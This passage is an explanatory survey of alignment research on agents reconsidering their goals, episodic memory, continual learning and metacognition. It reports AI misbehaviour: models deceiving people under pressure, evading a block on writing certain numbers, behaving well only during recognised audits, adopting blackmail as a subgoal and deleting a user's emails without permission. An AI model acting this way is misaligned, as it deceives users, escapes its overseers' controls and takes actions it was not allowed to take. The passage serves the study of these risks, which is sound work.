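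In a paper with the same title as the post, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) report preliminary tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models for two risk factors. The first is stepping back when doing so would change the model's priorities, and the second is having unstable preferences. Larger and more capable models showed more of both.

This trend fits the argument, but it doesn't show that a model will question its instructions. Herd points out that the tests measured whether models could move sensibly from a subgoal to the goal above it, but didn't directly measure how they reason about their highest goals. The models are also several generations old, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

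Herd looked for later studies in September 2025 and found none that tested this risk directly. Related experiments had shown models adopting harmful subgoals, such as blackmail, to complete an assigned task, which is a different problem because the models keep their original goal. Herd also reports an informal session in which Claude Opus 4.1, without prompting, produced the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. A single conversation can show that a model can produce such an idea, but not that it would act on it.

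Lucassen also proposed a test of whether developers could block dangerous thoughts. A model has to find the prime factors of 20, while software prevents it from writing any factor that isn't prime, including 10. In one imagined outcome, the model writes that half of 20 is 12 and gives the wrong answer. In another, it notices the mistake and its inability to write the number, spells out "ten" instead, and solves the problem. The second outcome would be more worrying, because a model that can evade this block might also evade a block on reasoning about its values.

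Blocking could also go too far and damage useful abilities. Lucassen imagines manipulating a person's brain so that their highest priority is building a huge mound of dirt. Keeping the person from asking why they are shovelling might require suppressing their ability to step back from the task at all. The person might then never stop to drink and would die before the mound was very large. Lucassen therefore suggests testing whether agents can still complete long tasks after prolonged blocking.

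### A memory of past actions as a risk and a safeguard

An agent that reconsiders its goals may use a record of its past actions. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) examines how such records affect safety. Episodic memory is memory of particular events one took part in, and an action log can supply a simple version of it.

One risk is deception. To deceive people over many steps, a model has to keep track of what it did and what it told them, although it can deny a single action without remembering anything. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to break the law in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. The scratchpad also gave the model room to think, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

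Memory can also improve an agent's situational awareness, meaning its knowledge of its own circumstances. This usually helps the agent work, because it learns what it can do and what its users want. But an agent that remembers earlier safety audits could learn when they happen or what they look like, and then behave well only during them.

An agent's accurate memory can lead to a harmful plan even when the agent has no intent to deceive. DeChant imagines a household robot that sees its owner go to a neighbour's flat to borrow sugar. When the owner later asks it to bake cookies, the robot goes into the flat itself, because it never understood that the owner had asked permission.

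The same memories can make an agent easier to supervise. People can't watch everything an agent does, and they need an accurate history of its actions to explain why it acted as it did. DeChant adds that an agent's history may be unusually easy to withhold from it. An agent with internet access can look up most facts about the world, but it may have no source of information about its own past other than its stored memories.

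DeChant proposes four principles for the design of such memories:

- People should be able to interpret them.
- Users should be able to add and delete them.
- Users should be able to separate them from the rest of the system.
- The agent should not be able to edit them.

Current agents only partly follow the last principle, since some can edit their own notes or write the summaries that replace their history. A log that only grows comes closer to following it, if the agent can't alter the log. DeChant acknowledges that letting users delete memories can conflict with keeping the record accurate. The experiments by Pakhomov and colleagues show why accuracy matters in practice, since an agent may make worse decisions if its history omits an error whose effects remain.

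An agent could predict its own behaviour, find its own faults and plan around them without having conscious experiences. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the ability to model oneself from subjective experience. They guess that today's AIs are probably not conscious, though they say they become less certain every year. They expect that a superintelligence would have to model itself very well but would not need subjective experience to do so. They accept that self-modelling and subjective experience might be connected, but think anyone who believes this should argue for it explicitly.

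### Agents that keep learning

If an agent's weights stay fixed and it saves no notes, any conclusion it reaches about its goals disappears when the session ends. By 2026, researchers were considering how this would change with continual learning, in which an agent keeps learning while people use it. The agent could then retain a new interpretation of its goals and act on it in later tasks. If many copies share a memory, one copy's conclusion could spread to the others.

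A stored belief can have this effect even if nobody meant it to concern the agent's goals. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), Herd gives the example of an AI that concludes that "people" includes some animals or other AIs. Its commitment to being helpful and harmless to people would keep the same wording but now cover them too. Herd thinks it would be hard to prevent such changes while still letting the agent learn useful facts about its job.

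An agent's work could also shape its values. Developers choose a model's training tasks, but they have much less control over what it learns from in use. An agent that gets better results by pressuring customers may learn to manipulate people, as a salesperson might. Tests before release would also become less informative, because it is hard to simulate the months of connected experiences that an agent would later remember.

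How serious these problems are depends on how the agent learns. If it stores what it learns as text, a person or another model can read its notes, and developers can delete them to restore its earlier behaviour. Changes to the weights are harder to interpret, and without a limit on them, the agent could become very different from the version its developers tested. But text also has a weakness, because an agent can copy files more easily than it can copy a whole model.

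Continual learning could also help developers keep an agent aligned. They could correct a harmful habit soon after discovering it, and monitor the agent's memories as well as its actions. An honest agent could give better explanations, because it would still have access to reasoning that many harnesses now remove from its context.

### Could better self-monitoring improve alignment?

Herd gives a more favourable account of self-monitoring in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as deciding to double-check an answer or looking for the best case against a conclusion one favours. Herd argues that better metacognition would help a model catch both factual errors and actions it would not endorse on reflection.

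For the agent that deleted emails after compaction, a check for factual errors might have confirmed that it had deleted the right emails, but a check against the user's wishes could have led it to recognise that it had no permission to delete any. An agent that checks its actions against its highest goal may therefore behave better, provided that goal is to respect the user's wishes.

Herd also expects better metacognition to make AI more useful for alignment research. A model that produces convincing but wrong arguments, or agrees too readily with its users, could mislead researchers without having any harmful goal. Herd thinks this is more likely to lead to disaster than deliberate scheming.

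Models' self-monitoring seems to have room for improvement. In a November 2025 study described by Herd, Kargupta and colleagues compared the written reasoning of 18 models with that of people thinking aloud about the same problems. People spent more time thinking about their strategy, while models often rechecked claims they had already verified. Prompting models to use the kind of thinking that suited a problem sometimes helped substantially, but it made results worse almost as often. *AbstentionBench*, which Herd also cites, found that reasoning models were often worse than ordinary ones at declining to answer questions that had no answer.

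These studies measure how well models manage their reasoning, so they support the claim about alignment only indirectly. An agent with better metacognition would be more likely to notice when an action conflicts with its values, but also when its values conflict with each other. Whether this is good for alignment depends on how the agent resolves those conflicts, and Herd thinks the outcome is very hard to predict. An agent might conclude that its goal is to follow instructions as its developers intended, or decide that preventing harm means forcing people to be safe.

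Herd hopes that safeguards and an agent's existing good behaviour will last long enough for the agent to help solve the problem. Better metacognition would also make AI more capable and speed up its development, which could leave less time for that work. Herd therefore does not recommend improving metacognition, but suggests that the benefits for alignment might outweigh the added danger.
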